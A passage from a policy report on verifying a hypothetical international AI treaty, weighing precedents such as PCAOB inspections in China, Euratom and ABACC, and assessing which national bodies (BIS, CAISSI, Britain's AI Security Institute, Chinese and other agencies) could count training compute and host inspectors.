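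Chinese officials were nevertheless involved throughout. Requests for documents went through the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the country's stock market regulator, which said it would also "take part in and assist in" interviews, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*. American officials emphasised that their investigators could question witnesses directly. Both statements can be true, but they differ in emphasis. The law firm Hogan Lovells advised Chinese accounting firms not to answer the American regulators without involving Chinese authorities. Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation* (2022) notes that inspectors had to view a small category of "restricted data" in private, much as managed access protects a sensitive part of a chemical plant.

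The PCAOB had direct legal authority over companies but ended up with something close to escorted inspection. It still got useful results. It published its first inspection reports on firms in mainland China and Hong Kong in May 2023, and that November it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. Gensler, then the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, pointed out that the finding of complete access did not cover the quality of the audits.

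The access also needs defending. In February 2026 Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, told senators that new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, as Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*. In October the board's chairman spent four days in China, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The two governments have not published the full protocol, so outsiders cannot check the suspicions against its text.

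The case suggests that, for an AI agreement, the inspectors' rights matter more than whether an official is present. The inspectorate should choose the data centre, the records and the people it wants to question, and the government should have no power to change these choices. The sanction is also worth copying because it threatened every Chinese company listed in New York, which gave some of the country's largest businesses a reason to want the inspections to succeed.

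But the American board had leverage because companies wanted access to a huge stock market, and an AI inspectorate would have no market of its own. It would depend on member states to cut off trade or chip supplies, and few countries could withstand the consequences of doing that to the United States or China.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so its factory and export records would be among the best checks on any country's declaration. But most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China, which claims the island, would almost certainly refuse to let it join a treaty as one. Only a State Party can have a National Authority under the treaty, so Taiwan would not have one even if it has capable regulators.

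Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. According to the notes to *A Draft of a Treaty*, it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. The notes suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

Taiwanese officials could collect the chip makers' figures and escort inspectors, as a National Authority would, with the three-way agreement as the legal basis. The United States would be a difficult choice of third party, because under an AI agreement it would itself be under inspection, and its companies buy many of the chips. China might not trust figures that reached the inspectorate under American sponsorship. It would still have a strong reason to want them, since they would help to show how many chips American companies had received. An agreement between Taiwan's regulator and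 the inspectorate alone might suit China better, as long as the text avoided implying that Taiwan is a state.

More direct contact with companies could also help, because a contract with a company does not imply recognition of a government. A chip maker could, for example, agree by contract to send its sales records to the inspectorate. Taiwan would still have to allow the transfer, and the contract would not let inspectors force their way into a factory if the company changed its mind. The certification body that Trager and colleagues describe might face fewer difficulties, because it would certify jurisdictions and could be a private organisation set up without a treaty.

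### Training a model in another country

Suppose a Canadian developer rents 20,000 H100-class chips for 175 days in a Norwegian data centre owned by an American cloud company. The developer uses them for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, above the illustrative threshold. If all three countries have joined the reference agreement, which of them declares the run, and who takes the inspectors to the site?

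Norway knows where the chips are and can read the electricity meter, but it may not know whether the model was already partly trained when it arrived. If the developer had already used 4 × 10²⁵ operations on it elsewhere, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁶, and a Norwegian declaration alone would miss a quarter of it. Canada can make the developer reveal the total, but has no right to enter a Norwegian building to count chips. The United States can order the cloud company's headquarters to produce its billing records, although neither the developer nor the chips are in the country.

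The sensible answer is to split the work according to what each government can compel:

| Country | What it declares | What else it does |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, where the chips are | The number of chips and the hours each large customer used | Leads the host team, secures entry and can have the chips switched off |
| Canada, the developer's home | The run, and all the computation that went into the model | Obtains the developer's records and prosecutes false reports |
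| United States, home of the cloud company | Nothing about this run | Obtains logs and bills kept at headquarters |

The Norwegian and Canadian declarations would need a shared reference number. Otherwise the inspectorate might count one run twice, or fail to notice that two figures described the same run. With the number, it could check each declaration against the other. Norway would report 84 million chip-hours. At 40% of full speed, that comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which matches the Canadian figure. If Canada declared only 9 × 10²⁵, the run would appear to be below the threshold. Then either the chips ran at 30% of full speed, or the developer used 21 million chip-hours for something it had not mentioned. The inspectorate would ask both governments which had happened.

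Norway has to lead the escort because only its courts and police can get anyone into the building. The Canadian developer must therefore rely on foreign officials to protect its model, and they may not know which files are sensitive. Canada could send an adviser to point out the developer's secrets and suggest other ways to answer the inspectors' questions. The adviser should not be able to refuse a request, because if three governments and two companies could each do so, the inspectors might get little inspecting done.

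Under direct reporting, the data centre could send its chip-hours to the inspectorate and the developer could send its training record, with copies to Norway and Canada. The inspectorate could then compare them without waiting for two national bodies to finish their reviews. It would still need Norway's help to check the chips in person.

The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues cites research suggesting that an institute may be able to run its most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction. This model has a Canadian developer but was trained in Norway, so a treaty would have to specify which country's institute tests it. Canada's is the better choice, because the developer's staff are there and the finished model will probably be moved there. Norway would then have to accept the Canadian result, or keep the right to stop a training run on its territory that it considers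 dangerous.

Inspection is harder if one of the countries stays out of the agreement. If Canada stayed out, Norway could require every large customer to reveal its model's full training history before renting chips, but would have trouble checking the answer. If Norway stayed out, the inspectorate could not enter the data centre at all, and Canada's best option would be to forbid its developers to train above the threshold in any country that does not admit inspectors. *A Draft of a Treaty* would go further and bar countries outside the treaty from owning or operating AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Treaty members would have to enforce that ban against governments that had never agreed to it.

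## Which existing AI bodies could serve as National Authorities

In the last example, Norway can lead the escort only if some Norwegian office has the necessary legal powers and staff. In most countries the obvious candidates are the AI safety institute and the ministries that regulate technology. No existing body could do the whole job. The institutes understand AI but cannot compel anyone, and the ministries with legal powers mostly got them for other purposes, such as controlling exports or online content.

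### Seven tests from the chemical treaty

The chemical authorities' experience suggests seven tests for a candidate:

1. **Power to demand information.** Britain's chemical authority can serve a notice on a company and prosecute it for ignoring the notice. An AI authority would have to do the same to developers and cluster operators.
2. **Power of entry.** If a company refuses to admit inspectors, someone must be able to get a warrant within a day or two.
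3. **Power to punish.** Fines have to be large enough to matter to a company that spends billions on a training run.
4. **Technical skill.** The staff must be able to tell whether a declared run is plausible for the chips that supposedly performed it.
5. **Cleared staff.** Some clusters serve military or intelligence customers, so host teams need people with security clearances.
6. **Distance from industrial promotion.** An office that is supposed to help the national AI industry has a reason to overlook its violations.
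7. **Permission to share data abroad.** The American act that implements the chemical treaty lets officials pass company secrets to the OPCW, which other laws would normally forbid.

Some tests are harder to meet than others. One act of parliament could supply the legal powers and the permission to share data, but building a skilled team takes years. A candidate can also rely on another agency's power of entry, as the State Department relies on the Commerce Department's.

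Failing the sixth test should count as a warning rather than a disqualification, because the chemical authorities also do poorly on it. China's authority is in the industry ministry, and the American host teams come from a department that promotes exports.

### The American institute

The American institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

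CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assesses foreign models. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An international inspectorate's questions about a data centre in Texas could easily look like such regulation,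 so a National Authority with this mandate would have to both answer inspectors and resist them.

The centre also has a small budget and unstable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That would pay 20 senior frontier engineers $500,000 a year each, the low end of their pay range, and leave nothing for computers. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

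Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to work under the national cyber director and Kratsios, the science adviser who opposes global governance of AI. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others think the move could bring the centre more money and influence. A National Authority close to the president would probably answer an inspectorate faster, but other governments would have less reason to believe its answers.

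### The export control agency

In theory, BIS is a better candidate because it already hosts OPCW inspectors and seeks warrants. Under its chemical rules, companies must also let it see and copy the records behind a declaration. If a plant has changed owners, the previous owner must produce any records that were not transferred with it. An AI authority would need the same power, since AI companies often buy one another or hire away whole teams.

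BIS also controls exports of AI chips, so it has records of which foreign buyers received licences for them. It knows much less about chips that stay in the United States, because domestic sales need no export licence. Its power to enter chemical plants comes from the chemical weapons act and does not extend to data centres.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to extend export law to AI models by sending Anthropic a confidential letter. The letter ordered the company to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew the models from everyone. The models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026).

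Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can require a company to get a licence for a particular kind of export by writing to it, without first issuing a general rule. This letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to nearly all foreigners. It also treated access to a model as an export, although users see only the model's answers, not its weights. The essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", and a company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

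The episode shows that BIS can act against a single AI company quickly and without warning, which few other candidates can do. But it leaves open whether BIS can demand notice of a training run, because a developer could train a model in Texas, use it only internally and never export anything.

Export law would also complicate inspections. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country. According to the essay, access to a model's weights would probably count. If Commerce put a model under such controls, a Brazilian inspector might need a licence to examine its weights. BIS could issue that licence itself, which is a practical reason to give it the host team's job.

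### The June executive order

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs several departments to create a classified process for testing how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives CAISI's parent institute only a consultative role.

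Developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order calls this voluntary and rules out using it as authority for a licensing system. In practice, companies have had less choice. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes how, later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to customers vetted by the government, under pressure from the administration. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the framework voluntary "in name only".

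This access would come too late for the reference agreement, which requires a declaration before training starts. The access begins when a model is nearly ready for release. It also depends on the model's skill at hacking, so a very large training run might never trigger it if it produced a model that was poor at hacking.

The NSA has cleared staff and technical experts, and intelligence officials are gaining influence over AI policy. In October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). But an agency that spies on other countries would be a poor choice to receive their inspectors or vouch for American declarations. The NSA could instead help a civilian authority with clearances and with sites that serve intelligence customers.

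### American bills for outside evaluators

Several proposals in Congress would create a legal right to examine AI companies. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Trahan's office explains how the bill would work in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Each very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the government. The evaluator could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

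Such an order could suspend a model's training, its use inside the company, and its release. Violations would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million and prison terms of up to ten years, according to the legislative tracker PRIA. The act would apply to models above 10²⁶ operations, the same as the illustrative threshold for the reference agreement.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the evaluators and write most of the rules within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the office exists only as one line in the definitions. The bill gives it no budget and no special authority to hire experts. An earlier draft would have given similar duties to CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical staff above the normal federal scale. The Under Secretary could also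 raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so the office could not respond if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

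Hashim (2026) compares the two texts in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape their developers' control. Anthropic has said it will revise the part that overrides state laws.

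Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) stationing evaluators inside the laboratories and giving government the power to block risky training.

Another bill would give the institute itself a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

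If one of the evaluator bills passed, a National Authority could use the evaluators to check company records, but their duties would need to change. Ten thousand undeclared chips are not an imminent catastrophe, so finding them would not trigger the 72-hour report under either bill. The bills impose duties on developers, so a cloud company that only rents out chips might have none. An inspectorate would have little confidence in a self-certified evaluator that the inspected company had chosen and paid. Licensing evaluators, as in the FRONTIER Act, would help, especially if the National Authority assigned them to companies.

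### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute has the best technical record of the candidates. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has tested leading models before their release, including an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it tested with its American counterpart in 2024. If the Associated Press comparison is right, its budget is about $80 million a year. It works closely with the intelligence and defence agencies, so it should be able to provide cleared staff.

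The institute has no legal powers. Parliament did not create it, and no statute obliges a company to give it a model, answer its questions or admit its staff. Ministers said in 2024 that they planned to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and establish the institute in law, but they had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025.

Even with a statute, the institute would need new expertise. Its staff study what models can do, but the reference agreement requires them to establish how much computation took place and where. The British chemical authority knows more about declarations and host teams but has no particular knowledge of AI.

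Another British candidate for the legal work is Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would regulate the cyber security of large data centres, with Ofcom as a regulator. Ofcom would have to know where the data centres are and could demand information from their operators, so it would be sensible to add a duty to report computation to it. Without that duty, its powers over data centres would cover only cyber security.

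### China

China has the opposite difficulty. Its regulators are powerful but were set up to control other things. The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees online content and data. Under rules in force since August 2023, it and other departments can inspect public generative AI services, require providers to explain their training data and algorithms, and order a service to stop. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

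These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to a company that trains a model and keeps it for its own use, regardless of the size of the training run. Much of the review also concerns the political content of a model's output, which does little to prepare the regulator for counting chip-hours. The regulator could acquire that skill, but it might also struggle to win foreign trust because it is best known abroad for censorship.

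China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology already hosts the country's permanent office for the Chemical Weapons Convention and licenses commercial data centres. It therefore has experience with both international inspectors and the buildings they would visit. Its main drawback is that it also promotes the Chinese chip and AI industries, so it would be checking companies it has to help.

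China's counterpart to the foreign institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which research organisations launched in February 2025. Its participants include Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The association represents Chinese researchers internationally and has no legal power over companies. It could supply specialists to a host team or help draft technical rules, but another body would have to sign the declaration.

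A Chinese authority would also need explicit permission to share what it learned. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An inspectorate is neither, but a cautious company would probably still refuse to share data with it until a law or a ministry allowed it.

China would move fastest by repeating the arrangement it uses for chemicals, with the industry ministry as coordinator. Other countries might reasonably ask that the Cyberspace Administration or another body check the declarations before the ministry sends them.

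### Five other countries

South Korea has come closest to passing the necessary law. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the largest models to assess their risks and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A decree defines these models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of computation, along with other conditions. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents and send officials into a company's premises. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act also exempts AI built solely for defence or national security, and the ministry, which enforces the act, also promotes the industry. The ministry could get technical help from the Korean AI Safety Institute, which is part of a public research institute.

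Japan's institute is in a public agency linked to the economy ministry. The AI promotion act of 2025 requires companies to cooperate with the government and allows it to investigate harmful uses of AI, but contains no penalties. The act may be enough to gather information from large Japanese companies, which usually follow official guidance. A foreign cloud company with something to hide would have less reason to comply.

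Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre has helped lead international testing exercises, but as part of a university it has no power to search data centres. Singapore's government relies mainly on voluntary guidelines for AI, so a ministry would need new powers to serve as the National Authority.

India set up its institute in 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies under the electronics and IT ministry. The country's computer emergency team, CERT-In, can already demand information from data centres to deal with cyber security incidents, and refusal is a crime. India's chemical authority shows that the country is willing to create a stronger body when a treaty requires one.

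Canada opened its AI safety institute in late 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. A bill that would have regulated powerful AI systems died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. The institute would have no legal powers, and it would have little independence from the promoters of Canadian AI because it is attached to the federal industry department.

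The table gives a judgment on each body. "Partly" usually means the body has a power for a related purpose, such as export control, or that the power is too weak. "Unclear" means public information is not enough to decide.

| Body | Demand information | Enter sites | Punish | AI skill | Cleared staff | Distance from promotion | Share data abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISSI | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
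| US: BIS | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| UK: AI Security Institute | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No |
| China: industry ministry | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear | No | No |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No |
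| South Korea: science ministry | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear | No | No |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No |
| India: AI Safety Institute | No | No | No | Partly | Unclear | No | No |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No |

BIS is not rated "No" on any criterion, mainly because it has done similar work for chemicals and exports. Only the South Korean ministry has a "Yes" for demanding information, but it receives risk reports rather than advance notice of a run.

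### The institutes' international network

Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, but not China.

The new name fits because members compare methods for testing models and sometimes run the same tests on the same model. The first such exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Members tested its general knowledge, its ability to answer in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when summarising a text. Later exercises covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision.

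Such exercises are useful because small choices change the results. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test's instructions can significantly alter a model's score. If the Japanese and British institutes obtain different scores for the same model, they can compare their procedures and find out why. Institutes would need to agree on methods before a treaty could depend on any of their tests.

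Verification has to allow for the possibility that somebody is lying. An inspector has to find out whether there is an undeclared model, or another 10,000 undeclared chips. Joint tests cannot establish this, however carefully ten institutes repeat them, because they examine only a known model that its developer has made available.

Test results are also harder to turn into a finding of compliance. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions probably cannot help someone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them correctly is not necessarily dangerous. The reference agreement relies instead on counting operations, which the network has little experience doing.

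The network could still help National Authorities by training their staff and agreeing on how to measure a run. It could not serve as the inspectorate without a treaty, new powers and members from every country with large clusters.

### Would inspection duties cost an institute its access?

Many people in the field would rather keep the institutes out of enforcement. Developers currently show the institutes unreleased models, discuss weaknesses and sometimes remove safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do. If the same staff could report a company to a foreign inspectorate or help prosecute it, the company might share much less, with lawyers attending meetings and engineers answering only the questions they were asked.

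Industry's public statements lend some support to this concern. When CAISI announced its agreements in May 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised it for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). RANE reports that after the restricted release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access to become the long-term default.

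Aviation offers better evidence because it shows what people did. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes and offered them some protection from punishment. Many distrusted the offer because the agency could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports and removing the names, and the programme still runs. The regulator wanted the same information throughout, but it mattered a good deal who collected it.

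An institute may also lose less than it fears. The developers that cooperate most willingly are probably those with the least to hide, so voluntary access is weakest where an inspectorate would need it most. Voluntary access also depends on politics, as the renegotiated American agreements show. And companies benefit from granting it, such as by getting expert testing and credit for allowing it.

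In June, the US government put heavy pressure on both Anthropic and OpenAI. By August, OpenAI was nevertheless asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. So coercion by one part of the government did not turn OpenAI against an institute in another part. This is limited evidence, because OpenAI may simply have preferred a friendly institute to a stricter regulator, and CAISI was not applying the pressure.

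BIS's work on chemical inspections also suggests that companies can both fear an office and find it helpful. This works because they cannot refuse the inspection and welcome help with it. An AI developer can choose whether to show an institute an unreleased model, so the comparison supports compulsory chip counts better than compulsory disclosure about such models.

How much the institute is likely to lose therefore depends on which duties it takes on. Advising on how to count chips should do it little harm, but signing declarations, serving notices and collecting evidence for prosecutors could harm it a lot. A treaty can avoid most of the damage by giving those jobs to another body.

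### A ministry with an institute as its technical arm

A Porton Down scientist already advises the officials in British chemical inspections. For AI, a ministry or regulator would similarly be the National Authority, and the institute would supply the specialists.

In the earlier example of the company that declared 20,000 chips and may have 30,000, the ministry receives the inspectorate's request, serves notice on the company and gets a warrant if it refuses. The ministry also leads the host team and signs the official comments on the findings. The institute's specialists check whether the logs are consistent with the declared run, examine the inspectors' equipment and suggest ways to answer a question without exposing the weights. If the company turns out to have lied, the ministry decides whether to prosecute.

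The institute would need a barrier between these specialists and the staff who run voluntary tests of models. What a developer reveals in a voluntary test should stay with the testers, and the law should forbid the ministry to demand it. An exception seems unavoidable for evidence of an undeclared run above the threshold, because the government could hardly withhold it and still claim to comply with the treaty. Companies should know about this exception before they sign a testing agreement, though it would discourage some from signing, mainly those with an undeclared run.

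In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could lead and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could advise. Both belong to the Commerce Department, so the Commerce Secretary could order them to cooperate. The State Department could handle correspondence with the inspectorate, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. CAISI would be the weak point. It would need a permanent director, more money and a mandate that did not include fending off foreign regulation. In Britain, Ofcom or a new office could hold the powers and the AI Security Institute could advise. South Korea already has a ministry with powers and an institute with expertise, and would mainly need larger fines and a requirement that companies report training runs in advance.

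The split has drawbacks. Two bodies have to agree under time pressure, and officials who do not understand the technology may accept bad advice or ignore good advice. The ministry should therefore have a few technical staff, and the institute should assign named people to host teams in advance so that nobody has to negotiate for them after a 48-hour notice arrives. A small country may have too few specialists to staff inspection and voluntary testing separately. If it has one large data centre and no leading developer, it can do without voluntary testing and put its experts in the ministry.

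## Regional bodies that stand between states and inspectors

A regional intermediary is a body that collects declarations or inspects companies in several countries and reports to a global inspectorate. Countries with too few specialists to staff their own authority could share one with their neighbours.

Two regional bodies have worked alongside the IAEA for decades. Euratom, the nuclear community linked to the European Union (EU), is a supranational inspector with its own powers over companies, granted by its members. ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, is a mutual inspectorate, in which each country's experts inspect the other's sites. The EU's AI Office is so far only a regulator and reports to no inspectorate. With new legal powers, it could become a body like Euratom, or one that sends member states' experts to check one another.

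### Euratom's powers over companies

Euratom's founders signed its treaty in 1957, 11 years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires anyone who runs a nuclear installation to declare its basic technical features to the Commission and keep records of the material the installation uses or produces. The operator must tell its own government that it has reported, but does not need the government's approval first.

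Inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. The government can send officials with them, as long as the officials do not delay the inspection. If a company refuses entry, the Commission asks the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get access.

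The Commission can also punish a company directly by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial or technical help, putting the company under outside administration for up to four months, or taking away its nuclear material. In 1990 it placed a German fuel manufacturer under administration after a breach of the rules. An AI equivalent of the harshest sanction would be to take away a company's chips.

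Governments limited Euratom's authority. Its inspectors check that companies use material as they have declared, so a country with nuclear weapons can declare a military use. The inspectors also cannot follow material into defence production or military stores. Ozga (2001) found that the founders of regional nuclear bodies similarly set aside useful controls to protect their economic and political sovereignty.

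Euratom's rules change slowly. A 2022 evaluation found that its 2005 reporting rules had gradually become less effective, mostly because of changes in technology and the nuclear industry. The replacement took effect in July 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). A three-year delay might be acceptable for nuclear accounting, but it could leave a computation threshold badly out of date.

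### When two inspectorates visit the same plants

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that no one is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Euratom's members already had inspectors and wanted to keep them. The Soviet Union objected that American allies would be inspecting themselves.

Seven European states, Euratom and the IAEA agreed on the compromise in 1973. Under the IAEA's *INFCIRC/193* (1973), Euratom collects the companies' reports, checks them and sends the IAEA monthly accounts. The IAEA verifies Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements. The IAEA may have to read especially sensitive design documents at Euratom's premises instead of taking copies. The same rule would be sensible for the plans of an AI data centre.

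Under the agreement, both sides were to avoid unnecessary duplication, but they did not. At some plants IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors work, and at others the two formed joint teams. *Safeguards in the European Union*, written from inside the IAEA by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, reports that the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in the Euratom countries in 1990. Euratom probably took at least as many, though about half the total would have been enough.

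In April 1992 the two organisations agreed on a New Partnership Approach. Its main rule was "one job, one person", with quality checks so that each organisation could rely on the other's work. At an ordinary power reactor, for example, one inspector from either organisation could make the quarterly visits between the annual stocktakings. They also agreed to share laboratories and replace some visits with cameras and automatic measurements.

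The table shows how much the IAEA's own work fell. A person-day is one inspector's visit to a site on one day, for up to eight hours.

| Site | IAEA person-days a year before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First plant making fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium | 650 | 330 |
| Second plant of the same type | About 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 expected later |
| German uranium fuel plant | 450 | 65 |
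| All inspected sites in these countries | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

The overall fall of 60% is larger than the partnership's own effect, because two large facilities had shut down. The first plant in the table was also not fully operating. The German plant is more convincing evidence. The IAEA cut its effort there by 86%, mainly by making only the inspections its own criteria required and sending one person to the routine ones. Some of the earlier work had therefore been unnecessary, even without a partner to share it.

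Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, insisted that the agency would not delegate its safeguards tasks, because it had to reach its own conclusions. This limited the savings but also answered the old Soviet complaint.

An AI agreement could avoid much of the duplication by dividing the work before inspections begin. In the data centre with 30,000 chips in 3,750 servers, a pair of inspectors checking one server a minute would need 62.5 hours for a full count, so two separate counts would take 125 hours. If regional inspectors counted everything and global inspectors recounted a random tenth, the total would be about 69 hours. If the regional team had recorded 37 servers wrongly, the recount would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of them.

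### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina developed sensitive nuclear technology under military governments and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades. After civilian rule returned, their presidents issued joint declarations between 1985 and 1990 and visited each other's enrichment sites. In July 1991 the two countries signed an agreement limiting nuclear energy to peaceful uses and creating ABACC to verify compliance.

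ABACC borrows most of its inspectors from the nuclear organisations of Brazil and Argentina, and sends them to inspect sites in the other country. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Before a visit, the inspectors collect the site's latest accounts, a sampling plan and their equipment from ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. At the site they compare the accounts with the operator's records, count and weigh material, take samples, and check seals and cameras.

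The inspectors then judge the results themselves and recommend what to do about any discrepancy. Their report has to be complete because they are not permanent staff and cannot easily follow it up. Headquarters evaluates it again and informs the national authority of the country inspected. An unresolved discrepancy that becomes an anomaly goes to ABACC's governing board, which has two members from each country.

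Even with ABACC, each country has kept its own national authority to supervise companies. ABACC's advantage is that the people checking each country come from the neighbour with the most reason to worry about it.

The system is fairly small, covering 75 facilities and other locations in 2021, 50 of them in Argentina. Despite the pandemic, ABACC did 114 inspections in 2020, which took 889 inspector-days including preparation and follow-up. Marzo and colleagues work at ABACC and naturally call it a success, but more than 3,200 inspections in 30 years are solid evidence that two former rivals can sustain such an arrangement.

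### One visit, two conclusions

In December 1991 Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that took effect in 1994. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) sets out in a separate protocol how ABACC and the IAEA cooperate. They inspect together where they can and have agreed on about forty sets of procedures for sharing equipment. The arrangements for enrichment plants include unannounced visits and wiping surfaces to collect traces of uranium.

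Each agency must still reach an independent conclusion. The IAEA takes account of ABACC's technical effectiveness, but it must make its own measurements and observations. If the agencies disagreed about the material at a site, ABACC could not settle the matter for the IAEA.

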